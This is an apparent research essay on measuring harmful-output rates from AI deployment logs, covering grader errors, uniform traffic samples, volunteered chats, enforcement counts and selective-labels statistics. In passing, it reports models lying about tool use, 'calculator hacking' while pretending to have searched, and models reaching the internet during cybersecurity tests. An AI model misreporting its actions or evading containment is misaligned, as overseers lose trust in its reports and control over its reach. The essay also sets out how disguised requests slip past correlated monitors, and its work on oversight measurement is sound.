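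A grader can also fail because nobody acts on its output. The ordering agent's language-model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The automated check didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues also found that the system tended to miss problems that depended on several turns, such as a confirmation that referred to an earlier order. A chatbot grader with the same weakness would tend to miss harm that develops gradually.

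#### Comparing models with the same grader

Companies may want to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for each new model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the Rogan–Gladen correction for model graders, using error rates estimated from a separate set of human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that reusing these rates is safe only if they are the same for every model's answers.

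For example, an old model and a new one might each produce harm in 0.1% of unflagged conversations, and a grader might catch 90% of it. The grader's false-positive rate is 0.1% on the old model's answers and 0.2% on the new model's, which are longer. The apparent rates of harm are then 0.19% and 0.29%. If the company corrects both with the old model's error rates, it gets 0.10% for the old model and 0.21% for the new one, and wrongly concludes that harm has doubled.

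Fiedler found a real case in which reusing a grader's error rates reversed the result of a comparison. The grader judged two models' answers to biology questions. Its quality, measured as *r* − *f*, was only 0.09 on one model's answers but 0.38 on the other's. The corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The correction divides by *r* − *f*, so any mismatch in the error rates has a larger effect when the grader is weak.

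An alternative called prediction-powered inference uses fresh human labels for each model. The company has the grader label a large random sample and has people label a random part of it. The estimate is

human rate + λ × (grader's rate in the large sample − grader's rate in the human-labeled part),

where λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For example, people find harm in 0.10% of 3,000 conversations, and the grader labels 0.23% of the same conversations harmful but only 0.20% of a larger sample. The human-labeled part probably contained slightly more harm than usual, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate falls to about 0.085%. If the grader is poor, λ will be close to zero and the human labels will determine the result. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed reliable when the shared correction did not.

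### Objections to reading unflagged conversations

The most serious objection concerns privacy. People whose conversations raised no suspicion may not expect a stranger to read them, and some companies' rules forbid it. Dobi and colleagues say that Pinterest labels content and metadata without users' identities, limits access and retention, and never uses the labels to act against anyone. These safeguards also suit chats, but a conversation can identify its author even without a name attached. The police force in the study by Relins and Birks went further by deleting every word that wasn't on an approved list, which removed about 7% of the text, before giving the researchers the logs. The researchers also ran their model inside a secure facility.

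Machine labeling can reduce the number of conversations that people read, and OpenAI has published measurements from uniform samples of its traffic. But a company still needs some human labels to measure its grader's error rates. In an audit of 3,000 conversations, people would read about one in every 330 unflagged conversations. The company could limit the audit to users who have agreed to such reviews, but the result would describe only those users. If people with something to hide are more likely to refuse, the estimate of *q* will be too low.

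Reviewer time is a smaller obstacle. In the running example, an extra 3,000 reviews would add 30% to the workload. The company could offset this by reading only a random 7,000 of its 10,000 flagged conversations. Its estimate of the number of harmful conversations in the queue would then have a standard error of about 32, which is negligible next to the 348 for harmful conversations that were never flagged. However, about 1,200 harmful conversations in the queue would go unread, and nobody would act on them. A company that needs to review every flag for safety reasons should therefore fund the audit separately.

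The rates of very rare harms are the hardest to estimate. Torabi and colleagues at Facebook had about 1,000 labels a day for each group of policies, and on many days none of them was a violation. For these policies, Facebook reported an upper limit on the rate instead of an estimate. The researchers pooled at most 30 days of labels, about 30,000, because a longer window could have hidden important changes. In simulations with a true rate of three in 10,000, their Bayesian methods gave reliable upper limits with a little over 20,000 labels. For another policy, with a rate of 26 in 10,000, the methods needed 50,000 labels because the relation between score and violation varied more.

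Pooling and better sampling don't help enough if even a few harmful conversations would be unacceptable. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find nothing harmful, there could still be as many as 990 harmful ones in the month. To lower that limit to ten, they would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find nothing. For harms such as help with building a weapon, random audits can show whether the classifier is missing a large number of cases, but the company has to look for the individual cases in other ways.

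## Published measurements from AI deployment logs

AI companies have published several kinds of figures from their deployment logs. What readers can infer from each figure about the harmful-output rate depends mainly on how the company chose the conversations.

| How the company chose the conversations | What the figures can support |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample of traffic | A rate for the traffic eligible for the sample |
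| Prompts that had made an earlier model misbehave | A failure rate on those prompts |
| Conversations that users volunteered | A rate for the volunteers, and a rough guide to other users |
| Full scan by a model, with people reading only what it marked | A minimum number of harmful conversations |
| Bans, and reports to authorities | A count of the company's own actions |

Most of the published rates use labels from a language model, so they also need correcting for the model's labeling errors.

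### A uniform sample of ChatGPT traffic

The published figures closest to a harmful-output rate come from OpenAI's work on deployment simulation, which forecasts before a new model's release how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that point. The new model writes the next answer, and graders built on GPT-5 Thinking check it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. After release, the same graders label a uniform sample of the new model's real answers, which gives a rate to compare with the forecast.

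The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. No harm classifier selected the conversations, so the measured rates don't depend on assumptions about what a classifier missed.

In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the graders found disallowed sexual content in 110 of every 100,000 answers, harassment in 63 and unsafe answers about self-harm in about four. The study gives no combined rate, but if the graders were right, between 0.11% and 0.31% of answers contained disallowed content. The lower limit is the rate for sexual content alone. The upper limit is the sum of the rates for all 11 kinds of disallowed content, 312 per 100,000, which would be the combined rate if no answer fell into two categories. The share of conversations with at least one violation could be higher or lower.

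### Prompts that had caused misbehavior

OpenAI's usual safety tests include sets of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Like the conversations in a review queue, they come from real traffic but are far more likely than the rest of it to involve harm. The results for hateful content show how poorly the failure rate on such prompts tracks the rate in ordinary use:

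| Model | Failures on challenging prompts | Rate in real traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 0.011% | about 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 0.038% | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 0.018% | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on challenging prompts halved while the rate in real traffic more than tripled. An analyst who calculated the ratio between the two rates for GPT-5 and applied it to GPT-5.4 would have estimated a real-traffic rate of about 0.006%, one-seventh of the measured rate. One possible reason is that a fixed set of prompts based on older models' failures may miss the new model's failures.

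Williams and colleagues compared predictions from a uniform sample and from challenging prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The uniform sample predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in seven. Over all 27, the uniform sample was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

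Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the rate in real traffic changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. With extremism excluded, the uniform sample was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven, a much less decisive result.

The researchers also forecast the rates themselves. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models to turn failures on challenging prompts into a rate. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers. The last column shows the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

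| Category | Measured after release | Forecast from uniform sample | Forecast from challenging prompts | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
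| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The uniform sample gave better forecasts than the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories that have both. The researchers had registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and the uniform sample's were initially better in eight categories (*p* = 0.006). They then corrected an error in the forecasts from challenging prompts, which reduced the number to six (*p* = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the final result should not count as confirmatory.

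The comparison is good evidence that no fixed factor converts a failure rate on selected material into an overall rate. It is weaker evidence of how wrong an estimate from a review queue would be. A classifier picks new conversations for the queue every month from the current model's output, so the queue can reflect new kinds of failure that the classifier recognizes, whereas the challenging prompts reflect old ones. The correction was also crude, since each line was fitted to only three points. Neither method used recorded selection probabilities, so the study doesn't test the weighted estimates a company could make from a well-designed log.

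### Errors that remain in a uniform sample

The study's worst forecast came from the uniform sample and concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real traffic in the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors appeared in this test too, so the main problem was the simulation, not the choice of conversations. The simulation used different software from the live product, and tools such as the browser may have behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

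The simulation was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its error was smaller in 11 of 20 categories but slightly larger on average (*p* = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between the two models, so for those the previous rate was already a good forecast. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation had the smaller error in eight of those.

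The average also depends heavily on a few categories. The scoring rule penalizes a forecast more when it gave the observed count a lower probability, so common kinds of misbehavior can affect the average more than rare ones. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking together account for more than the whole deficit. Dropping them after seeing the results would bias the comparison against the simpler forecast, but their influence shows that 20 categories provide little evidence about which forecast is better.

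If a company already measures its current model's rate of harmful output with a uniform sample, it can therefore use that rate as a good first guess for the next model. A company that reviews only flagged conversations can't do this because it doesn't know the current rate either.

The same graders labeled the simulated answers and the real ones, so their errors affect both the forecasts and the measured rates. If the graders missed half of all harassment, both harassment rates would be half their true values and would still agree. OpenAI had checked the graders in earlier work, but close agreement between the forecast and measured rates is not further evidence that the graders are accurate.

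The study excludes enterprise accounts, temporary chats and some other traffic. It also excludes users who don't allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models. The measured rates are too low for ChatGPT as a whole if harmful answers are more common in those users' chats, but the study has no data on whether they are.

Finally, rates change even when the model stays the same. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of the weekly variation. A company that compares one week of an old model with one week of a new one could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model.

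#### Misbehavior that nobody has defined

Because a grader can count only the misbehavior it is instructed to look for, the researchers also ran an automated audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misaligned behavior. They found none. They had predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations.

At that rate, a new kind of misbehavior would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The argument relies on the assumption that the audit's recall is high enough to find every kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this is one earlier case, where the audit method would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. That behavior was relatively common, so the case is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer or subtler ones.

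The current method cannot measure very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a uniform sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as Pinterest does for posts.

### Conversations that users volunteered

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private traffic, but they can use conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat is a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, gathered by offering users free access to ChatGPT models in return for their consent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 of these chats at random and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the final answer in each. They then compared each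 model's rates of misbehavior in the rewritten answers with those in its real traffic.

The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average for the GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 models, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Such estimates are useful to a company that knows nothing about its rate of harmful output, but they are too imprecise to show whether a safeguard has cut harm by half.

In the main study, chats from WildChat predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

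The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehavior involving tool use, such as claiming to be working in the background. WildChat contains little tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled chats have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Even a random sample that represents WildChat well can't include uses of AI that the volunteers didn't try.

Sheahan and Carroll could measure these errors only because OpenAI gave them rates from real traffic. They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, and their ranking closely matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool (a rank correlation of 0.97 for the 11 models in both). But neither ranking used private traffic from the other companies, so the match doesn't show how often those companies' models misbehave in real use. Both methods may be measuring general quality. The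 judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favored models trained to similar policies.

### Rare events and the wording of the question

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI said it tolerates some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It also warned that small differences in method can change the results considerably because these conversations are so rare.

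The user figure is particularly sensitive to false positives. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, a typical user sends 100 messages a week, and one flagged message is enough to count the user. The estimate would then wrongly include about 0.1% of users, more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI may well count users more strictly, but readers need the false-positive rate and the counting rule to judge the estimate.

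Anthropic's largest published study of this type is also sensitive to false positives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts users' beliefs or value judgments, or leads them to act against their own values. They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or at most about 1,500 conversations. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for 750 of those.

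The ratings also measure only potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Researchers can use them to estimate the share of conversations that the model rates as risky, but not the share of people harmed.

The same study reports that disempowerment potential rose over time, but this trend comes from conversations where users had left feedback. It could therefore reflect a change in who chooses to leave feedback. The figure of one in 1,000 doesn't depend on feedback, so it is a better guide to ordinary use.

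Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about them, so the results depend as much on how the outside researchers word the questions as on the sample.

Suppose five conversations in a sample of 1,000 contain a real problem. If the prompt is "What is the main problem in this conversation?" and an answer is required, the model will output 1,000 problems. Most will be trivial, such as a slightly long reply, but a table of problem types would not show this. If the model can answer "none" and does so for 99% of the harmless conversations, the count falls to about 15. That is still three times too high, but the company can correct it after people check a sample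 of the answers. When an answer is required, the rate is 100% whatever the conversations contain, so there is no useful estimate to correct.

### A scan after the flags were lost

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so none of these exchanges were flagged for review.

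The raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent during the period. The scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the marked transcripts | Number | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful answers as a test) | 378 | 30, drawn at random |
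| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web does not mention a sample of the unmarked transcripts.

Dividing 1,197 by 133 million gives about nine per million, but this isn't a harm rate because the first figure is a count of transcripts, most of them tests or staff work, and the second is a count of exchanges. One transcript may contain many exchanges. The scan covered what people wrote, so it might have missed dangerous answers to innocently worded requests.

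The reading establishes that the 62 remaining transcripts contained no obvious misuse, but it is weaker evidence about the red-teaming. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 marked transcripts, the sample would still have had a 5% chance of containing no real misuse even if 34 of the 378 were real misuse. This matters because Anthropic wrote that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person and that a red-teaming role would have been enough, and such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job.

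Without knowing the scanner's recall, nobody can tell how many harmful transcripts it missed. The table shows the largest number that could plausibly exist if the scanner flagged none, assuming it has the same independent chance of catching each one.

| Scanner's recall | Most harmful transcripts consistent with catching none (95% level) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

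A full scan can give a very low upper limit on harmful output, even across 133 million exchanges, if its recall is known to be high. The weak point is the assumption that the scan misses each harmful exchange independently, since one contractor who disguised every request in the same way could have escaped it each time.

Reading a random sample of unmarked transcripts would reveal only widespread misses. If the exchanges made up ten million transcripts and staff read 3,000 unmarked ones without finding harm, up to about 10,000 harmful transcripts could remain. For harm this rare, Anthropic would also need to test the scanner on transcripts it knows to be harmful. Staff could start by counting how many of the red-teaming exercises that asked for dangerous biological help the scanner marked. The result would apply to requests like those of the red-teamers, who may have been more open about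 what they wanted than a real attacker would be.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other such gaps are now more likely to exist. A later search supports this concern. While investigating incidents in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

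It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage selected. These transcripts come from tests and training, so they provide no estimate of the rate of harm among users. But they show that a scan can fail by leaving out transcripts as well as by misreading them.

### Known sampling rates with few human labels

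Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude comes closer to a designed sample. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the sampling rates in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the most common coding tools, one monitor covers 25% of the traffic in which Claude might take an action with real consequences. It also covers 0.2% of other programmatic traffic that shows signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic.

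With known sampling rates like these, an analyst can use inverse-probability weights, so a problem found only through the 0.02% sample would count as 5,000 problems. However, Anthropic describes that sample's coverage as inconsistent, which makes the weight uncertain. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring.

The human labels are a bigger obstacle because they cover only the most concerning cases that the monitors flag. A second stage filters out common false alarms, and staff read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. In tests, this stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but Mowshowitz notes that in two instances it also discarded most of the real problems. To estimate a rate, staff would also have to read some cases that the second stage discarded and some that the monitors never flagged.

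### Bans, reports and case studies

Many of the figures that AI companies publish regularly count enforcement actions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The company may act against users who break its usage policy, terms of service or rules on supported regions, so it can ban an account because of where the user lives, regardless of what the model wrote.

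Suppose a company bans 500 accounts in a month for harmful conversations and 2,000 for connecting from an unsupported country. The next month it blocks those countries at sign-up, and bans fall from 2,500 to 500 even though the harmful-output rate hasn't changed. The count could also rise without any increase in harm if banned users open new accounts and the company bans them again. Dividing bans by total accounts wouldn't help much, because this would still omit harmful conversations that led to no ban.

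In its figures on child sexual abuse material, Anthropic lists 5,005 pieces of content reported to NCMEC for the second half of 2025 and 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026. The threefold difference doesn't measure growth, because the first figure counts pieces of content and the second counts reports.

About 84% of the 2026 reports came from hash matching and another 2,018 from a classifier for new material, so better detection alone could raise the total. These systems also detect material that users upload, so the reports are weak evidence of what the model itself produces.

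Published case studies are even less useful for estimating a rate, because they don't show how many incidents the cases were selected from. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes selected cases of misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and cautions that they aren't typical. The cases show that certain kinds of harm occur and how they work, which can help a company write better classifier rules.

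Legally required reports don't necessarily fill the gap, because they only have to cover what the law specifies. For example, Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers content moderation only for the Claude.ai features the act applies to.

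## Evidence from changed thresholds, differing reviewers and second classifiers

A company that won't have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations can still learn something about them if it moves the flagging threshold, employs staff who differ in which conversations they pass on, or runs a second classifier over the same traffic. Each can produce labels that the original queue lacks, but any conclusion about conversations that remain unlabeled depends on an assumption.

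### Lowering the threshold

Suppose the company in the running example lowers its threshold and flags 10,000 more conversations. Reviewers read them all and find 300 harmful. The harm rate in the new score band is therefore 3%. This figure doesn't depend on any assumed curve, because reviewers labeled every conversation in the band.

Known harm rises from 4,000 to 4,300 conversations. The other 980,000 still have no labels, and if *q*′ is their harm rate, then

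harmful-output rate = 0.0043 + 0.98*q*′.

This has the same form as the original equation. With no assumption about *q*′, the rate could be anywhere from 0.43% to 98.43%.

The 3% is a poor estimate of *q*′, because the new band holds the previously unflagged conversations that the classifier scored as most suspicious. Applying 3% to the other 980,000 conversations would add 29,400 harmful ones and give a total rate of 3.37%. That figure is an upper limit if harm never becomes more common as the score falls. Under the same assumption, the limit before the change was 5.35%.

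The new labels rule out two earlier curves because they include 300 harmful conversations in the first 10,000. The steep curve from the hard-threshold example had only 80 among the 20,000 that scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the logistic curve implied about six below the old threshold. But very different curves still fit the new labels. If the harm rate halves with each further 10,000 conversations, about 300 harmful ones remain and the total rate is 0.46%. If it drops to 0.3% and stays there, 2,940 remain and the total is 0.72%.

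Reviewing a random 1,000 of the new flags would be enough to estimate the 3% figure to within about one percentage point, and the company could use the time saved to try an even lower threshold.

Pooling the old and new flags hides most of this information. It lowers the queue's precision to 21.5%, which an analyst who didn't know about the change might mistake for a fall in harm. *Beyond the Training Distribution* notes more generally that selective labels can make the relation between features and outcomes appear to shift when it has not.

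### When traffic changes at the same time

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that the traffic stayed the same. To estimate how much harm the new band contained in the previous month, the company can use the change in the old queue, which has labels from both months. If confirmed harm above the old threshold rose from 4,000 to 5,000 cases, and harm in the new band grew by the same proportion, the 300 cases found there correspond to 240 a month earlier. This adjustment fails if harm in the new band grew because users had learned to keep their scores just below the old threshold.

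Applying the lower threshold to a random half of accounts during the same month is more reliable. Reviewers would find about 150 harmful conversations among 5,000 new flags, a rate of 3%. That rate would also apply to the other half, because both halves cover the same dates and their users are the same on average.

Changing the threshold may also change what users do. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a similar situation, in which the decision-maker learns outcomes only for cases that score above a threshold and the population responds to the model in use. For example, the new band might have contained 500 harmful conversations if users had not reacted. But because flagged requests are blocked, users reword 200 of them and get lower scores. Reviewers find the remaining 300, and the 200 reworded ones go unlabeled. With random halves, the company could detect this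 by comparing the two groups' score distributions. Users have less to react to if flagging has no visible effect.

Blocking also changes the output that reviewers are supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted many false positives when it released the model, using a classifier to block biology requests and send them to a less capable model. If a company later narrows such a classifier, labels from the earlier period show how many of the newly unflagged requests were dangerous, but not how often the stronger model would have given a harmful answer, because it didn't answer them.

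### The selective-labels problem and contraction

Differences between people can reveal outcomes that a single decision-maker would have left unknown. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses these differences to test whether a predictive model would make better decisions than human judges. The outcome is whether a released defendant returns for a court hearing.

Their method, called contraction, starts with the most lenient judge, whose released defendants include many that other judges would have jailed. It requires that cases be assigned to judges at random. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 defendants per judge:

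1. The most lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them fail to return.
2. A stricter judge releases 700, and 120 of them fail to return, which is 12% of all the defendants this judge received.
3. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest 200 to match the stricter judge's release rate.
4. If 100 of the 180 failures are among those removed, 80 remain. The model's failure rate is 8%, compared with the stricter judge's 12%.

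The analyst knows the outcome of everyone left on the list, so she doesn't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. But the method can't evaluate a release rate above 90%. It also depends on how much the model and the lenient judge agree, since the model might have released some of the 100 defendants this judge jailed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice and concluded that it was useful for comparing human decisions with machine predictions. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) report in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that research using contraction on bail cases showed that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

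Judges can differ enough for such comparisons to be informative. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey reported that the most severe judge in their data imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to that court, while the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

However, contraction gives a single number. In an earlier version of their paper, *Learning under Selective Labels with Data from Heterogeneous Decision-makers* (2023), Chen and colleagues argue that any such number is likely to be biased. Without a strong further condition, several failure rates are compatible with the same data. Lakkaraju and colleagues had already noted that their estimate could be biased, and gave a limit on the bias.

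### Triage staff as an instrument

Later work treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whose outcomes become known but is otherwise unrelated to those outcomes. Chen and colleagues set out three conditions, which translate to a review queue as follows:

- Staff differ in how readily they pass a flagged conversation to full review.
- Which member of staff receives a conversation is unrelated to whether it is harmful, among conversations with the same recorded data.
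- The member of staff affects the recorded label only by deciding whether the conversation gets one.

Suppose a company's triage staff look briefly at each flag and pass some to full review. The company distributes the flags among the staff at random, and 40% of them are harmful, although nobody knows this. The last column shows what each worker's results imply about the harmful share if the flags that worker held back could be anything from all harmless to all harmful.

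| Triage worker | Flags received | Passed to full review | Confirmed harmful | Possible harm rate among all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 24% to 94% |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 600 | 340 | 34% to 74% |
| Inclusive | 1,000 | 900 | 390 | 39% to 49% |

Because assignment was random, all three ranges describe the same harm rate. Ignoring sampling error, that rate must lie between the highest lower limit, 39%, and the lowest upper limit, 49%. Chen and colleagues prove that no narrower range is justified without further assumptions.

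Here both limits come from the inclusive worker's results, but a more perceptive colleague could improve on them. For example, a colleague who passed on only 700 flags but found 395 harmful conversations would raise the lower limit to 39.5%. If the company also assumes that the flags the inclusive worker held back were no more harmful than those passed on, the upper limit falls to about 43%.

The ranges can also show that an assumption is wrong. Suppose another worker's confirmed share were 52%, above the inclusive worker's upper limit of 49%. With this many flags, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the assignment wasn't random or the workers' conversations were labeled by different standards.

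#### Getting a single estimate

Under one more condition, the instrument gives a single rate instead of a range. With *Z* for the triage worker, *R* for full review and *Y* for harm, the formula is

harm rate = Cov(*RY*, *Z*) / Cov(*R*, *Z*),

calculated among conversations with the same recorded data. With two workers, this is the difference in their confirmed shares divided by the difference in the shares they passed. For the strict and inclusive workers, it is (39% − 24%) / (90% − 30%), or 25%.

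This estimate must be wrong, because the inclusive worker alone confirmed harm in 39% of the flags. The formula measured the harm rate among the additional flags that the inclusive worker passed. Those were harmful less often than average, since the strict worker had also passed most of the obvious cases.

The formula is right only if any hidden information that changes how much workers differ in passing flags is uncorrelated with harm. This holds if, for example, all workers use hidden information in the same way and their chances of passing a flag differ only by a constant. The strict worker passed 60% of harmful flags and 10% of harmless ones. A colleague whose chances were 30 percentage points higher for both, at 90% and 40%, would pass 360 harmful and 240 harmless flags. The formula would then give (36% − 24%) / (60% − 30%), or 40%, which is correct.

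Real triage staff are unlikely to behave this way, because someone who decides to pass more flags will probably add the next most suspicious ones, not a random selection. Chen and colleagues also regard the condition as often implausible. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar division in its own setting. It obtains partial answers when decision-makers have information beyond the recorded data, and single answers when labels are missing at random and a strict form of positivity holds.

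Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of rejected applications. They then trained classifiers on the remaining outcomes. The method based on ranges produced more accurate classifiers than the one based on the formula, even when the formula's condition held. The researchers suggest that the ratio is hard to estimate from limited data. The experiment supports using ranges to train a classifier, but it didn't test estimates of an overall rate, and the simulated officers may have been simpler than real ones.

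Another way to get a single figure is to extrapolate to an imaginary worker who passes every flag. Economists have applied this method to bail judges in New York City. It is much safer when a worker already passes nearly every flag. In the triage example, a straight line through the moderate and inclusive workers' results reaches 40.7% at a pass rate of 100%, close to the true 40%. Without the inclusive worker, a line through the other two workers' results would have reached 47%.

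#### What random assignment has to cover

Many companies give difficult flags to experienced staff, which breaks the second condition. If the inclusive worker is a specialist whose flags are 60% harmful, they might confirm harm in 58% of them, and the company would wrongly take 58% as a minimum for the whole queue. Comparing the scores, languages and account histories of the flags each worker received may reveal this, but only if the log records whatever the company used to allocate them. The company can avoid the problem by assigning flags at random.

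The third condition can fail even with random assignment. A triage worker's note, such as "clearly dangerous", may influence the final reviewer's label. Hiding both the note and the worker's identity from the final reviewer is safest.

None of this provides evidence about *q*, the harm rate among unflagged conversations, because triage staff see only flagged ones. To learn about *q*, the company would need to vary the flagging itself, for example by randomly assigning accounts to different thresholds. The most inclusive threshold would still limit what the comparison can establish. If it flags 5% of conversations, the worst-case range for the harmful-output rate is still 95 percentage points wide.

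### Two classifiers and the capture–recapture estimate

A second classifier can search the traffic that the first one did not flag. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. The same calculation, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many harmful conversations both classifiers missed.

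Suppose the company's usual classifier finds 4,000 harmful conversations, as before. A second classifier, run independently on all 1,000,000 conversations, finds 3,000, and 2,400 of these are among the first 4,000. People have reviewed every conversation that either classifier flagged.

| | Second classifier flagged it | Second classifier missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier flagged it | 2,400 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
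| First classifier missed it | 600 | unknown | |
| Total | 3,000 | | |

The first classifier caught 2,400 of the 3,000, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all harmful conversations, the total is 4,000 / 0.8, or 5,000. In general,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both.

Together, the two classifiers found 4,600 distinct harmful conversations, and both missed an estimated 400 more. This gives an estimated harmful-output rate of 0.50%. Counting only the 4,600 gives a minimum of 0.46%, which holds as long as the labels are correct.

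The estimate of 5,000 assumes that the classifiers' misses are independent, so a harmful conversation missed by one is no more likely than any other harmful conversation to be missed by the other. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 4,940 to 5,060, but it relies on the same assumption. If the misses are not independent, the error can be much larger.

#### Classifiers that miss the same cases

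The following hypothetical traffic produces exactly the same three counts, although it contains 6,500 harmful conversations:

| Wording of the request | Harmful conversations | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4,500 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Disguised | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 6,500 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |

The two classifiers' misses are independent among plainly worded conversations, but both classifiers do badly with disguised wording. The second classifier finds only plainly worded harm, so measuring the first classifier's recall on the conversations the second one found gives 80%, while its recall for all harmful conversations is 62%. The resulting estimate leaves out 1,500 harmful conversations.

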